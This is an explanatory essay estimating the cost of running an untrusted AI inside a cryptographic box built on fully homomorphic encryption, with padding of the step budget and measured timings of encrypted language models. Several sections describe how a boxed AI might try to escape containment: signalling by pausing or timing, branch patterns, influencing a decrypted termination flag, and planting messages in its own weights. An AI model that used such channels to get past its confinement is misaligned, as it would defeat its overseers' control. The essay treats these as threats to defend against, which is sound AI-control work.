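# Whether encryption and worst-case padding make cryptographic boxes for AI too costly to use

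## What a cryptographic box is and why its running time is fixed in advance

A cryptographic box is a way of running an untrusted computer program under encryption, so that its operators only ever decrypt a chosen output that has passed a check. It is intended for a powerful AI whose goals nobody can vouch for. In principle, the box lets operators get a proof or a design, for instance, from the AI without giving it any chance to act on the world while it works. But encrypted computation is slow, and a boxed run must also last for a number of steps chosen before it starts, even if the AI finishes early.

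Paul Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed the scheme while he was working in cryptography; he later became known as an AI alignment researcher. He started from a weakness of ordinary confinement. Operators can deny an AI a network connection and even a screen, but it still needs a computer to run on. Computers give off heat and electromagnetic radiation, and it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with those. His barrier is mathematical instead, and works roughly like this:

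1. The operators generate a public key, which can only encrypt, and a secret key, which decrypts. They keep the secret key well away from the machine that will run the AI.
2. They encrypt the AI's code, together with whatever data it may use, under the public key.
3. On the machine, an ordinary unencrypted interpreter (a program that executes other programs) runs the encrypted code. Everything the AI computes, including what it writes to its output channel, stays encrypted.
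4. "After some time", in Christiano's words, the operators destroy the AI.
5. A verifier, meaning a simple program that checks the AI's answer, runs on the encrypted output, again under encryption. Its verdict is one encrypted bit, and the operators decrypt that bit.
6. If the verdict is yes, they decrypt the approved output and nothing else. If it is no, they decrypt nothing.

In the original story, the AI had to write a second AI that would pass an automatic test of friendliness. The operators would then run this second AI under encryption and decrypt only its output. Readers objected that nobody knows how to write such a test. Christiano largely agreed, and added a note presenting the box as a general quarantine, useful for any problem with a unique answer that a program can verify. This is the version whose cost is worth working out. A comparable check already exists. *HE-Guardrail* (Min,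 Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter for an encrypted language model in which an encrypted bit selects either the model's answer or a stock refusal.

Step 3 puzzled several of Christiano's readers, who thought that this kind of encryption hides data but not programs. He answered that a program is data to its interpreter. If the code is encrypted and given to the interpreter as input, someone watching the machine learns only the code's length.

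If the AI could affect its surroundings in some way that a feasible computation could detect, an observer could tell an encrypted run of the AI from an encrypted run of some harmless program, which would break the encryption scheme. The box is therefore as strong as the scheme, provided the secret key stays isolated. Encrypted computation is usually used to protect data from the machine that processes it, as when a hospital sends encrypted records to a cloud company. Here the operators use it to protect the machine, and everything near it, from the data. Terrisse (2023), in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, calls this task the "malign computation problem".

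### Adding and multiplying without the key

Christiano's scheme needs fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Ko, 2025) defines FHE as encryption that lets anyone compute directly on encrypted data and get a result that decrypts to the output of the same computation on the unencrypted data. The basic operations are addition and multiplication.

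A toy scheme on whole numbers shows how computing on encrypted data can work. The secret key is an odd number, say 1001. To encrypt a bit, we add a large random multiple of 1001 to a small number that is even for 0 and odd for 1. So 5 + 37 × 1001 = 37,042 is an encryption of 1, and 3 + 52 × 1001 = 52,055 is another. The key holder decrypts by finding the distance to the nearest multiple of 1001 and checking whether it is odd or even. Anyone can add and multiply the ciphertexts (encrypted values) without the key. The sum, 89,097, is 8 above a multiple of 1001, so it decrypts to 0, which is right for 1 + 1 when only odd and even count. The product is 5 × 3 = 15 above a multiple, so it decrypts to 1, which is right for 1 × 1.

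A public key for this scheme is a list of encryptions of 0. To encrypt a bit, you add a few of them, chosen at random, to the bit. Anyone could work out the secret from numbers this short, so real schemes use enormous numbers or rely on hard problems about lattices.

Addition and multiplication are enough because they can express the logic gates that computers are built from. For bits x and y, NOT x is 1 − x, x AND y is xy, and x OR y is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Gates connected together form a circuit, which is a computation written as a fixed list of operations, with no loops or branches that depend on the data. Any computation that runs for a known number of steps can be written as a circuit whose size is not vastly larger than the number of steps.

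The small numbers in the toy scheme are its noise, which grows as ciphertexts are multiplied. Multiply four copies of 37,042 together and the noise becomes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. That is more than half of 1001, so the nearest multiple is now 376 away on the other side. Because 376 is even, the ciphertext decrypts to 0, when the right answer is 1. Real schemes fail in the same way unless the noise is controlled. One remedy is to keep computations short. *A Haskell to FHE Transpiler* (2025) describes "levelled" schemes, which can handle only a limited number of gates, known when the keys are made.

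The other remedy is bootstrapping, which Craig Gentry introduced in the first FHE scheme. The machine holds an encrypted copy of the secret key. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, the machine uses this copy to run the decryption procedure on it under encryption. Decryption removes noise, so the result is a cleaner ciphertext of the same bit, which stays encrypted throughout. Bootstrapping requires the assumption that encrypting a key under itself reveals nothing, which is standard but hard to prove.

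Bootstrapping also accounts for much of the computation. *ComputeFHE* (Taşel and Çiftçi, 2026) calls it a major bottleneck in practice, and in the encrypted language model described in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), one bootstrap takes about a thousand times as much computation as a multiplication. But bootstrapping lets an encrypted computation run for as long as someone supplies the computing resources, so noise is not the reason a boxed run has to stop at a particular step.

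### Why nobody outside can see the program finish

The running time of a cryptographic box is fixed in advance because the machine works through a circuit. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, lists the lack of native branches and loops first among the difficulties of writing encrypted programs. When an ordinary processor reaches an "if", it looks at a value to decide where to jump, which it can't do when the value is encrypted.

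Programmers replace the missing "if" by computing both outcomes and selecting one arithmetically. Mouris, Tsoutsos and Maniatakos (2018), in *TERMinator Suite*, write the selection as (1 − sel)·x + sel·y, which equals x when the encrypted bit sel is 0 and y when it is 1. Taşel and Çiftçi's software library does this automatically. Their introductory example adds 42 and 10, then subtracts 5 if the sum is above 50 and adds 5 if it is not. The program always does both the subtraction and the addition, and the full computation takes 91 bootstraps with standard gates, or 52 with the library's optimized ones. Reading one item from an array at a secret position likewise requires processing the entire array, since skipping an item would reveal that it was not the one being read.

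A loop that runs "until done" is harder to handle than an "if". Its exit condition is an encrypted bit, which the machine cannot act on. *Towards a DSL for hybrid secure computation* (2025) concludes that programmers must control loops only with unencrypted data. The loop is therefore given a fixed length. Someone sets a step budget, which is the number of steps to run, before the run starts, and the machine carries out all of them.

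Here is a program small enough to follow by hand. It receives an encrypted number, in this case 15, and looks for the smallest divisor above 1 by trying 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in turn. The step budget is five. Besides the answer a, the program keeps a finished flag f, and both start at 0. At each step it computes a test bit t, which is 1 if the divisor d goes into the number, and then makes two updates:

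a becomes f·a + (1 − f)·t·d

f becomes 1 − (1 − f)(1 − t)

| Step | Divisor d | Test t | Answer a afterwards | Flag f afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The program finds its answer, 3, at step two and carries it unchanged to step five. Five also divides 15, so without the flag, step four would overwrite the 3. On the machine, the last three columns exist only as ciphertexts, which change at every step even when the values inside them do not. An observer sees five rounds of the same operations, and would see the same for 14, where the program finds the answer at step one, or for 35, where it finds it at step four. For 49 the program would need a sixth step, so the run ends with the flag still at 0 and no answer, and it takes as much computation as the others.

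Engineers who built encrypted processors ran into this early and call it the termination problem. *Virtual Secure Platform* (Matsuoka, Banno and colleagues, 2020) describes a small but complete processor that runs compiled C programs under FHE. When a program finishes, it jumps to its own address repeatedly, and the circuit detects this and sets an encrypted termination flag. The key holder decides how many clock cycles the host should run, and that number is public. It has to be something of a guess because, as Turing's halting problem shows, no general method can work out in advance how long an arbitrary program will take. The same limit applies to unencrypted programs, but whoever runs one can wait and see when it finishes.

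*KVSP*, the public implementation of Virtual Secure Platform, includes a demonstration of guessing how many cycles a program needs. The user encrypts a program that computes the fifth Fibonacci number and has the host run it for 30 cycles. The flag that shows whether the program has finished decrypts to false. The user then has the host resume from a saved state for another 30 cycles, after which the flag decrypts to true and the answer is 5. Having to try again is a small nuisance for a cloud customer, but in a cryptographic box, decrypting the flag at cycle 30 lets out a bit that the AI has influenced.

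How much work the fixed length wastes depends on the program. Mouris and colleagues' private insertion sort always makes the maximum number of comparisons, which is 4,950 for a list of 100 items. An ordinary insertion sort would make 99 if the list were already in order, and roughly 2,600 on average if the order were random. So the encrypted version makes 50 times as many comparisons as the ordinary one in the best case, and a little under twice as many on average.

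Language models fall in between. A model goes through the same operations to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) whatever the text is about, so a single token involves almost no waste of this kind. The waste comes from the number of tokens. Kanpak and Unat's system takes 544 seconds per token to run GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The number of tokens to generate is public and helps fix the whole sequence of operations before the run begins. A reasoning model that could have stopped after a thousand tokens still has to compute every token in its budget.

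### Signalling by pausing

Years after the post appeared, a commenter told Christiano that he was too optimistic because real systems leak through side channels. The commenter cited timing attacks, as well as Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in ordinary processors that exposed secret data. An AI might alternate pauses with long and short stretches of computation to send something like Morse code to anyone watching the machine. A reader had raised a similar concern in 2010, that a message could be hidden in the pattern of the program's branches.

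Christiano replied that the comparison fails. Timing attacks work against a computer that handles unencrypted secrets, such as the one that does the encrypting, and that computer does need protection. The theory already assumes that the computer running the encrypted program is hostile, so that computer's imperfections do no harm. An encrypted computation cannot be given the ability to pause, because the operations the machine performs cannot depend on what the AI is thinking. He added that this also guarantees that such computations are slow in practice.

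He seems to be right on both counts, as the toy program shows. The closest it comes to pausing is in steps three to five, when it has nothing left to do, but from outside those steps look like steps one and two. Kanpak and Unat leave timing and memory-access attacks out of their threat model for the same reason, since the sequence of operations and the memory addresses depend only on public values. The fixed running time is therefore part of the protection. If an operator lets the machine stop as soon as the AI is done, the AI can choose when to stop, and an observer can learn that choice by timing the run.

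### What a boxed run costs

Two numbers describe the price, both relative to a plaintext run, which is the same computation without encryption. The encryption overhead, h, is the cost of an encrypted run divided by the cost of a plaintext run of the same number of steps. The padding factor, p, is the step budget divided by the average number of steps the task needs. Then

cost of a boxed run = h × p × average plaintext cost.

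Suppose a task takes T steps on average, each plaintext step takes c units of computation, and the budget is N steps, where N = p × T. A plaintext run takes T × c units on average. The boxed run goes through all N steps at h × c units each, so it takes N × h × c units, which equals h × p × (T × c). If the toy program receives 14, 15 and 35 equally often, it needs 7/3 steps on average, and its budget of five gives p ≈ 2.1. With an invented overhead of h = 10,000, a boxed run would take about 21,000 times as much computation as the average plaintext run.

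The formula is exact only when every step takes the same amount of computation. In language models, later tokens tend to take more than early ones, because computing each new token involves all the text before it. A long budget therefore requires more computation than p implies. The verifier also adds some computation, though not much if it really is simple.

The overhead h and the padding p have different causes. The overhead comes from arithmetic on ciphertexts, especially bootstrapping, and cryptographers and chip designers can reduce it without knowing anything about the AI's task. Padding is needed because the operators don't know how long the task will take and want to hide when it ends. A chip that bootstraps ten times faster reduces h but doesn't change p. To reduce p, the operators have to choose tasks of more predictable length, accept that some runs will end without an answer,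 or reveal some information about when the AI finished. Other ways of hiding a computation may have a far smaller h, but they have the same p if they also hide when the computation halts.

A boxed AI is competitive if it is cheap and fast enough that a developer would choose it even when rivals run theirs unboxed. This is a demanding standard. *FHE can't save us* (2024), a skeptic's post, calls the price of boxing an "alignment tax" and argues that economic incentives are against paying it. Christiano's quarantine did not need to meet that standard. He described it as a technique for handling dangerous code "at great expense", and someone who wants one checked answer from an AI they consider too dangerous to run unboxed can pay far more for it than a company could pay for each customer query.

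## Measuring how much encryption slows a model down

To estimate the encryption overhead h for a language model, we need timings of the same step on the same hardware with and without encryption. Encrypted timings are no longer rare. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) count 20 systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters under encryption. They also find that the systems are hard to compare directly because their hardware, software and reported measures differ, so we need to check exactly what each team timed.

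Those 20 systems all use CKKS, an FHE scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. One CKKS ciphertext holds thousands of numbers, and one operation acts on all of them at once. The scheme can add the numbers, multiply them and shift them around. A language model also needs division, square roots and exponentials, which programmers have to approximate with long chains of multiplications. These chains require many bootstraps, which is the main reason Zirilli, Marincione and colleagues (2026) call current encrypted inference "prohibitively slow".

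A language model first processes its whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, and then generates its answer one token at a time. Many published timings cover only prefill. When a boxed AI reasons at length before it answers, generating tokens takes nearly all of the running time.

### Choosing a token without seeing it

Kanpak and Unat's AR-HE is the system closest to what a box needs. They published it in October 2026 as the first system to run the whole generation loop under CKKS on a GPU server. The key holder sends an encrypted prompt, goes offline, and later collects the encrypted answer.

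The difficult step is choosing the next token. A language model ends each step with a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them for GPT-2, and the simplest rule is to take the highest. A machine that cannot read the scores cannot do this directly, so AR-HE sharpens them until the largest is close to 1 and all the others are close to 0. A simple way to do this is to square every number, rescale the list to add up to 1, and repeat. One round turns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 into about 0.11, 0.66 and 0.24, and after four rounds the middle number is 0.9997. AR-HE also sharpens the scores repeatedly, but its procedure is more elaborate.

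The result is an encrypted list with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The machine multiplies this list by the model's embedding table, which holds the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Suppose the three tokens above have the embeddings (4, 1), (7, 2) and (3, 9). Then

0 × (4, 1) + 1 × (7, 2) + 0 × (3, 9) = (7, 2),

which is the embedding of the winner. The machine writes it into a place reserved for the next token and begins another step. It has processed every entry in the vocabulary, so it has no way to know which one it picked.

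The server could more simply send the scores back to the key holder, who would decrypt them, pick a token and return it encrypted. Kanpak and Unat calculate that this would save only 2.2% of the server's time, and that the key holder would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens. In a box, the key holder would also be decrypting unverified output at every token. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the key holder a larger role. The key holder decrypts the model's intermediate values at every normalization, softmax and activation function, computes those functions exactly, and encrypts the results again. A 103-token input to a model of 0.1 billion parameters took 6,683 seconds this way. The method suits a patient who wants to hide a genome from a cloud company, but someone boxing an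 AI would be giving another computer the model's unencrypted intermediate values dozens of times per run.

Kanpak and Unat timed each step of running GPT-2 small on one Nvidia H100 data-center GPU, with a context (the prompt plus the text generated so far) of about 32 tokens. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds. Generating each token originally took 4,715 seconds and 11,751 bootstraps. Skipping bootstraps whose results could never reach the output cut the time to 4,059 seconds. Packing several half-empty ciphertexts together before each bootstrap then cut it to 1,331 seconds. Finally, adding an encrypted version of the cache that ordinary language model servers keep, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, cut it to 544 seconds and 1,072 bootstraps.

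Since nothing is decrypted along the way, the number of bootstraps follows from a formula. For a GPT-2 small prompt of n tokens, with C ciphertexts reserved for the text, it is

96 × C × n + 731 × C + 52.

With 32 tokens and three ciphertexts, this gives 11,461, exactly what Kanpak and Unat counted. When they ran three different prompts of the same length on a smaller model, the bootstrap counts were identical at every step, and the running times differed by less than 2%, no more than between repeated runs of the same prompt. An operator can therefore calculate how much computation each step will take before running it.

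GPT-2 small has 0.12 billion parameters and is of little use for research. One step of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, did not fit in the GPU's memory, so Kanpak and Unat projected the time instead. They expect each generated token to need 4,260 bootstraps with the cache. At 368.4 milliseconds each, the bootstraps would take 1,569 seconds, or about 26 minutes. The projection counts only bootstraps. For GPT-2 small, the same projection is 27% below the measured time. If the gap is similar for Llama, a token would take about 36 minutes.

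### Faster results on the same model

Other teams report much shorter times for Llama-3-8B. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports 97 seconds per generated token on an A100, the GPU generation before the H100, with a total context of 512 tokens, 64 of them prompt. Cachemir also keeps an encrypted cache, but someone outside the encrypted computation supplies each new token. Kanpak and Unat estimate that leaving out the encrypted choice of token saves only about 2%, so this can't be why Cachemir is faster.

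Part of the explanation may be that the 97-second figure is optimistic. Yu and colleagues timed the parts of one layer, which add up to 3.02 seconds on the GPU, and multiplied by the model's 32 layers. *ROSETTA* (2026), which builds on Cachemir, reran it on an A100 with the same model and context length, and each token took 8.16 minutes, five times as long. On ordinary processors, both Cachemir's layer timings and the rerun give 4.25 hours per token. The disagreement is therefore about how much a GPU helps, and neither paper settles it. I would not rely on the 97-second figure without a full run.

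ROSETTA takes 5.18 minutes per token. Most of its speedup comes from functions such as 1/x, which CKKS handles badly. For these it switches to a second encryption scheme that allows table lookups on encrypted numbers. The table divides the range of x into short intervals and stores a straight-line approximation for each. For example, at x = 0.22 a small demonstration table gives 4.571, while the true value of 1/x is 4.545. One lookup takes about 5 seconds on a processor, while repeated multiplication takes 40 or more.

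Faster bootstrapping makes a larger difference. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that plans encrypted computations for one or more GPUs. With it, a bootstrap takes 18.8 milliseconds on one H100, about a twentieth of AR-HE's time. The two systems use different encryption settings, so a bootstrap does not do quite the same work in each. But if AR-HE's 4,260 bootstraps took 18.8 milliseconds each, they would take 80 seconds per Llama token instead of 1,569. This suggests that one or two minutes per token is achievable, though nobody has yet run the complete loop at that speed.

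The other large results are for prefill. You and colleagues process 128 encrypted prompt tokens through Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Using eight GPUs is almost four times as fast but takes about twice the computation, 202 GPU-seconds in total. Themis, the system described in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), takes 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for an older way of arranging the numbers in ciphertexts. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 43 seconds for Llama prefill on several GPUs.

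Reported prompt lengths can overstate how much text is encrypted. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts up to 4,096 input tokens but encrypts only the last 128. You and colleagues rebuilt this design for their prefill test. Encrypting only the end of a prompt is sensible when most of it is a public document, but in a cryptographic box everything the AI generates has to stay encrypted.

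### Calculating h

The plaintext speed is easiest to calculate from the hardware. To generate one token for one user, a GPU has to read every weight (the numbers that make up the model) from its memory. Llama-3-8B has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so a token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. On an A100, which reads 2.04 terabytes per second, it takes at least 7.9 milliseconds.

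A company with many customers spends much less time per token than this, because it processes requests in batches and each weight, once read, is used for every request in the batch. Speed is then limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion operations, and an H100 can do roughly 990 trillion a second at this precision. That works out to 16 microseconds per token, or about 51 on an A100.

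Both figures are the best a GPU could do. Real servers are slower, probably by less than a factor of two for one user and somewhat more for batches, so the true values of h are lower than those in the table by about the same factor. All the timings are for Llama-3-8B, with the user's text encrypted and the weights readable.

| Source | Encrypted step | GPU | Seconds | h for one user | h against batches |
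| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kanpak and Unat | 1 token, context 33 (projected, bootstraps only) | H100 | 1,569 | 330,000 | 97 million |
| Yu and colleagues | 1 token, context 512 | A100 | 97 | 12,000 | 1.9 million |
| *ROSETTA*, rerun of Cachemir | 1 token, context 512 | A100 | 490 | 62,000 | 9.5 million |
| *ROSETTA* | 1 token, context 512 | A100 | 311 | 39,000 | 6 million |
| Fan and colleagues | 128-token prompt | H100 | 366 | 76,000 | 180,000 |
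| You and colleagues | 128-token prompt | H100 | 94.5 | 20,000 | 45,000 |

For generated tokens, a reasonable working value for the overhead h seems to be about 40,000 compared with an unencrypted model serving one user, and 6 million compared with one serving batches. The 10,000 in the previous section's invented example was on the low side. At ROSETTA's speed, a thousand tokens would take 3.6 days on one A100, while an unencrypted run could take 8 seconds.

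The two values of h for a generated token differ by a factor of 150 on an A100 and 300 on an H100. Nearly all of this difference comes from the plaintext run. When a GPU generates plaintext for one user, it spends almost all its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units idle until batching gives them more work. An encrypted run keeps the GPU busy with a single user's token, so it has no comparable idle capacity for batching to use.

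Prefill shows that encrypted runs can share some work too. A prompt is a batch of 128 tokens, and the method of You and colleagues processes all 128 in about the time Yu and colleagues report for generating one token, though on a faster GPU. This is why the two values of h for prefill are so close. An operator who wanted 128 boxed attempts at the same problem could perhaps run them side by side and pay far less for each. Yu and colleagues believe their method would benefit from batching, but they timed only one run at a time.

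The right value depends on what the hardware would otherwise be doing. The one-user value suits someone with idle GPUs who wants a single answer, and it also shows how long they will wait. A company that would otherwise use the same GPUs to serve paying customers gives up millions of ordinary tokens for each token it generates in the box.

In long runs, the time per token can also grow with the context. In AR-HE, one ciphertext holds only four token positions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Kanpak and Unat project that for Mistral-7B, which has the same number of layers and the same packing as Llama-3-8B, a token at a context of 2,048 will take 31 times as long as one at 32. Applying that ratio to the Llama figure would give more than 13 hours per token. Cachemir packs attention scores for 1,024 tokens into each ciphertext. ROSETTA uses Cachemir's packing, and its time per token rises only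 from 5.2 minutes at a context of 512 to 6.8 minutes at 8,000. For a boxed AI that thinks for thousands of tokens, the packing matters more than anything else in AR-HE's design, so the sensible system to build would combine AR-HE's loop with Cachemir's cache.

It is harder to say how h changes for models much larger than Llama-3-8B, which are the ones people would want to box. Kanpak and Unat project 15,668 bootstraps per token for Llama-3-70B, 3.7 times as many as for Llama-3-8B, though the larger model has about nine times as many weights. Plaintext computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so h would fall by more than half if bootstraps were the only computation in the encrypted model. But the projection leaves out multiplications by weights, which also grow in proportion to the number of weights, so h may fall by less.

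Many of the largest models are also mixtures of experts, in which a component called a router picks a small part of the weights to use for each token. Under encryption the machine cannot read the router's choice, so it has to run every expert and then select among the results, just as it has to compute both sides of an "if". For a model that normally uses a sixteenth of its weights per token, h could be up to 16 times higher than for an ordinary model that needs the same amount of computation unencrypted. A developer planning to box a model would therefore do better to train one without experts.

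### The weights are readable

In every system in the table, the machine holds the model's weights unencrypted, and Fan and colleagues state that they don't protect them. This makes sense for a cloud company, which owns the model and only needs to be kept from learning about the customer's text. In Christiano's box, the AI itself is the danger, so the operators encrypt its program as well as the data.

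Kanpak and Unat's security proof describes a simulator that receives the weights, the length of the prompt and the number of tokens, but not the prompt. The simulator produces a fake record of the run that the machine could not feasibly distinguish from a real one. So the machine learns nothing else about the prompt or about anything the model computes from it. Because the simulator needs the weights, the proof does not show that they are protected.

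This still provides some of a box's protection, because the AI's thoughts during the run are ciphertexts and it cannot signal by pausing or by what it writes. But the operators lose control over the AI itself. Anyone who breaks into the machine can copy the weights and run the AI without a box, using a tiny fraction of the computation. If they can also guess the prompt, they can reproduce the run that was meant to be secret. Christiano's argument that an observer could not distinguish the AI from a harmless program also fails, because the observer can read the program.

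A more remote worry is that an AI might have influenced its own training enough to leave a message or exploit in its weights. Either would be fixed before the run, so it could not contain anything the AI worked out during the run. Theft seems the more serious danger. An operator who is confident of keeping thieves out, and who mainly wants to prevent the AI from affecting the machine while it works, might reasonably leave the weights readable.

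None of these teams measured how much encrypting the weights would slow the model down, but there are some clues. Craig Gentry, who invented the first FHE scheme and is now chief scientist of algorithms at the chip company Cornami, says more than 90% of a language model's computation involves multiplying encrypted data by readable weights, according to CybersecAsia's *Desilo and Cornami launch encrypted AI model that balances privacy and performance*. If the weights were encrypted too, all of that computation would involve multiplying ciphertexts by ciphertexts.

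Multiplying two CKKS ciphertexts takes longer than multiplying one ciphertext by unencrypted numbers. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials. To multiply it by an unencrypted number or list of numbers, the machine multiplies each polynomial in the pair by one other polynomial. To multiply two ciphertexts, it has to multiply each polynomial in one pair by each polynomial in the other, and the result has three parts. An operation called relinearization then turns these back into a pair, which takes far longer than the multiplication itself.

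Fan and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of how much encrypting the weights would slow a model down. The attention mechanism, which compares each token with the others, already multiplies pairs of encrypted values. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 128 tokens and the older packing, these multiplications took 7.3 seconds, while multiplication by the unencrypted weights took 36.8. Based on the model's dimensions, the weights require about 208 times as many individual multiplications as attention does, so multiplying two ciphertexts took about 40 times as long per multiplication. If the weight multiplications became equally slow, they would take around 1,500 seconds per layer, and the whole layer would take about 26 times as long as it does now.

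That is probably too pessimistic. The attention products are small, and much of their time goes into rearranging numbers within ciphertexts. Large products could do more useful work for each rearrangement. The machine can also add up many three-part results before it relinearizes the total, so it rarely performs that slow step and does only about twice as much arithmetic. Finally, 28 of the 36.8 seconds went into encoding the readable weights for CKKS, and encrypted weights would arrive already encoded. So encrypting the weights might multiply h by 2 to 25, which would raise it from the working value of 40,000 to between 80,000 and 1 million for one user.

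Memory could be the tighter limit. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Llama-3-8B needs 112 terabytes in their system before compression. They cut this by a factor of 100 by using a regular pattern in how CKKS encodes readable numbers. This compression doesn't work on ciphertexts, which are designed to look random and are also twice as large as the encoded readable numbers. The encrypted weights would therefore take up to 224 terabytes, the memory of 2,800 H100s. Cachemir's layout needs far less, only hundreds of gigabytes for the readable weights. If the encrypted weights need twice that, a dozen or two GPUs could hold them.

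A box also has to release its answer, a step that none of these timings include. Decrypted CKKS results contain small errors, and anyone who sees enough of these results may be able to work out the secret key. Kanpak and Unat's proof therefore assumes that the key holder never acts on a decrypted value where the machine's owner can observe it. Publishing the AI's answer breaks this assumption. The known remedy is to add random noise to the output, but choosing the right amount requires a proven limit on the errors, which Kanpak and Unat did not measure. Adding the noise would probably take little computation compared with generating the text.

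The same errors can change what the AI writes. On three test prompts, AR-HE's tokens matched those of the unencrypted model 24 times out of 24, 16 out of 16 and 5 out of 8. Wrong tokens often occur when the two best candidates have nearly equal scores, so the substitute is probably sensible in those cases. But Kanpak and Unat traced one failure to a bootstrap error that corrupted a calculation deep inside the model. A verifier would catch a bad final answer, but only after the operators had paid for the run.

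### What special chips could change

Several groups have designed chips specifically for FHE, and Intel is developing one called Heracles. Designers often report speedups over ordinary processors, but GPUs have already achieved most of that gain. Yu and colleagues found that an A100 ran Cachemir 158 times as fast as a large server processor, or 31 times as fast in the slower rerun. A chip 1,000 times as fast as such a processor would therefore be roughly 6 to 32 times as fast as an A100.

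Jayashankar and colleagues give a more useful comparison. On ordinary GPUs, their software matches the speed of a chip design called CraterLake. It comes within a factor of 2.3 of another design, ARK, and within a factor of 4.4 of Cinnamon, which uses several chips together. If Cinnamon's advantage carried over to generating text with Llama-3-8B, h would fall from about 40,000 to 9,000 for one user. The advantage per chip may be larger, since the software uses several GPUs to keep up. But these chips require the most advanced manufacturing and packaging, and Jayashankar and colleagues consider them impractical for wide production at present. Cornami promises speeds "orders-of-magnitude faster than traditional encrypted approaches", but it states no baseline, so we can't convert this claim into a value of h.

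Better software has recently brought larger gains than these. A system from 2025 took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, under encryption on an A100 GPU. A system by You and colleagues now takes 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU. Some of the improvements would also help on special chips, since doing fewer bootstraps saves time on any hardware. Even if software and chips each made encrypted text generation ten times faster again, h would still be about 400 for one user with readable weights, and 60,000 for a company that could otherwise fill its GPUs with batched requests.

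## Choosing a step budget and working out the padding

The padding factor p depends mostly on how well the operators can predict how many steps the AI will need. If they know the task well, p might be about 2. If they have only a rough idea how long it will take, p is more like 10, and some runs will still end without an answer.

### What has to be padded

A boxed machine cannot adapt its work to hidden data, so it runs to the end of its budget of steps or tokens, computes both sides of every branch, scans memory it doesn't need, and runs every expert in a mixture-of-experts model. Only the extra steps and tokens count towards p. The extra branches, memory reads and experts add work to each step, so they raise h instead.

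For ordinary programs, memory is the worst of these. A reader of Christiano's 2010 post worked out the slowdown for a program with 500 megabytes of memory. Each instruction has to involve all 500 million bytes to hide which one it uses, so the program would run at least 500 million times slower, before counting the slowdown from encryption itself. Christiano agreed that an ordinary program would be very slow and suggested writing the AI in a highly parallel language instead.

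Oblivious RAM reduces this overhead in other settings by repeatedly moving and re-encrypting the stored data, so that the addresses a program accesses look random whatever the program is doing. One access to 500 megabytes of data then takes hundreds or perhaps thousands of reads. But the machine needs the next address in unencrypted form, and in a box that address is encrypted, so the key holder would have to stay online and decrypt an address for every access. Homomorphic RAM avoids this by first turning the data into a much larger structure, in which the machine can look up an encrypted address directly. So far this is mainly a theoretical result, and the structures are too large for practical use.

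A plain transformer, meaning a language model without experts, largely avoids the problem because it uses every weight and all the earlier tokens anyway. The only large table it reads at a secret position is the list of token embeddings, which AR-HE scans in full with little computation. The reader who calculated the 500 million had noticed in 2010 that a simulated neural network would suit encryption well, since the program has to evaluate all its connections.

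The advantage shrinks if the AI needs tools. Coding agents spend much of their time searching files and running tests. A boxed agent can't send commands to a computer outside the box, so a compiler or test suite would also have to run under encryption, with its branches and memory padded. A model that only generates text takes much less computation to box than one that also runs code.

### Running every expert

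Most of the largest open models do have experts. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Running all of them would multiply the computation per token by about

2,800 / 104 ≈ 27.

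Counting experts instead of parameters gives a different answer. The model card of *Kimi K3*, an earlier model with the same two totals, lists 896 experts, of which the router selects 16 for each token. That is a ratio of 56. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, warns readers not to confuse the two fractions. They differ because every token uses some of the weights, such as those for attention, whatever the router picks. Let A be the number of these weights and R the number in the experts that the router chooses among, both in billions. Then

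A + R = 2,800

A + (16/896) × R = 104,

which gives R ≈ 2,745 and A ≈ 55. An unencrypted token uses those 55 billion weights plus about 49 billion in the selected experts. Hiding the router's choice makes the 49 billion grow 56-fold and leaves the 55 billion alone. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so 27 is the figure to use.

The penalty for running every expert has been growing. It is about 10 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23 for the newer Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, going by the parameter counts in *What Broke & Why*. If the working value of 40,000 for h also applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, running every expert would raise h to about 1.1 million.

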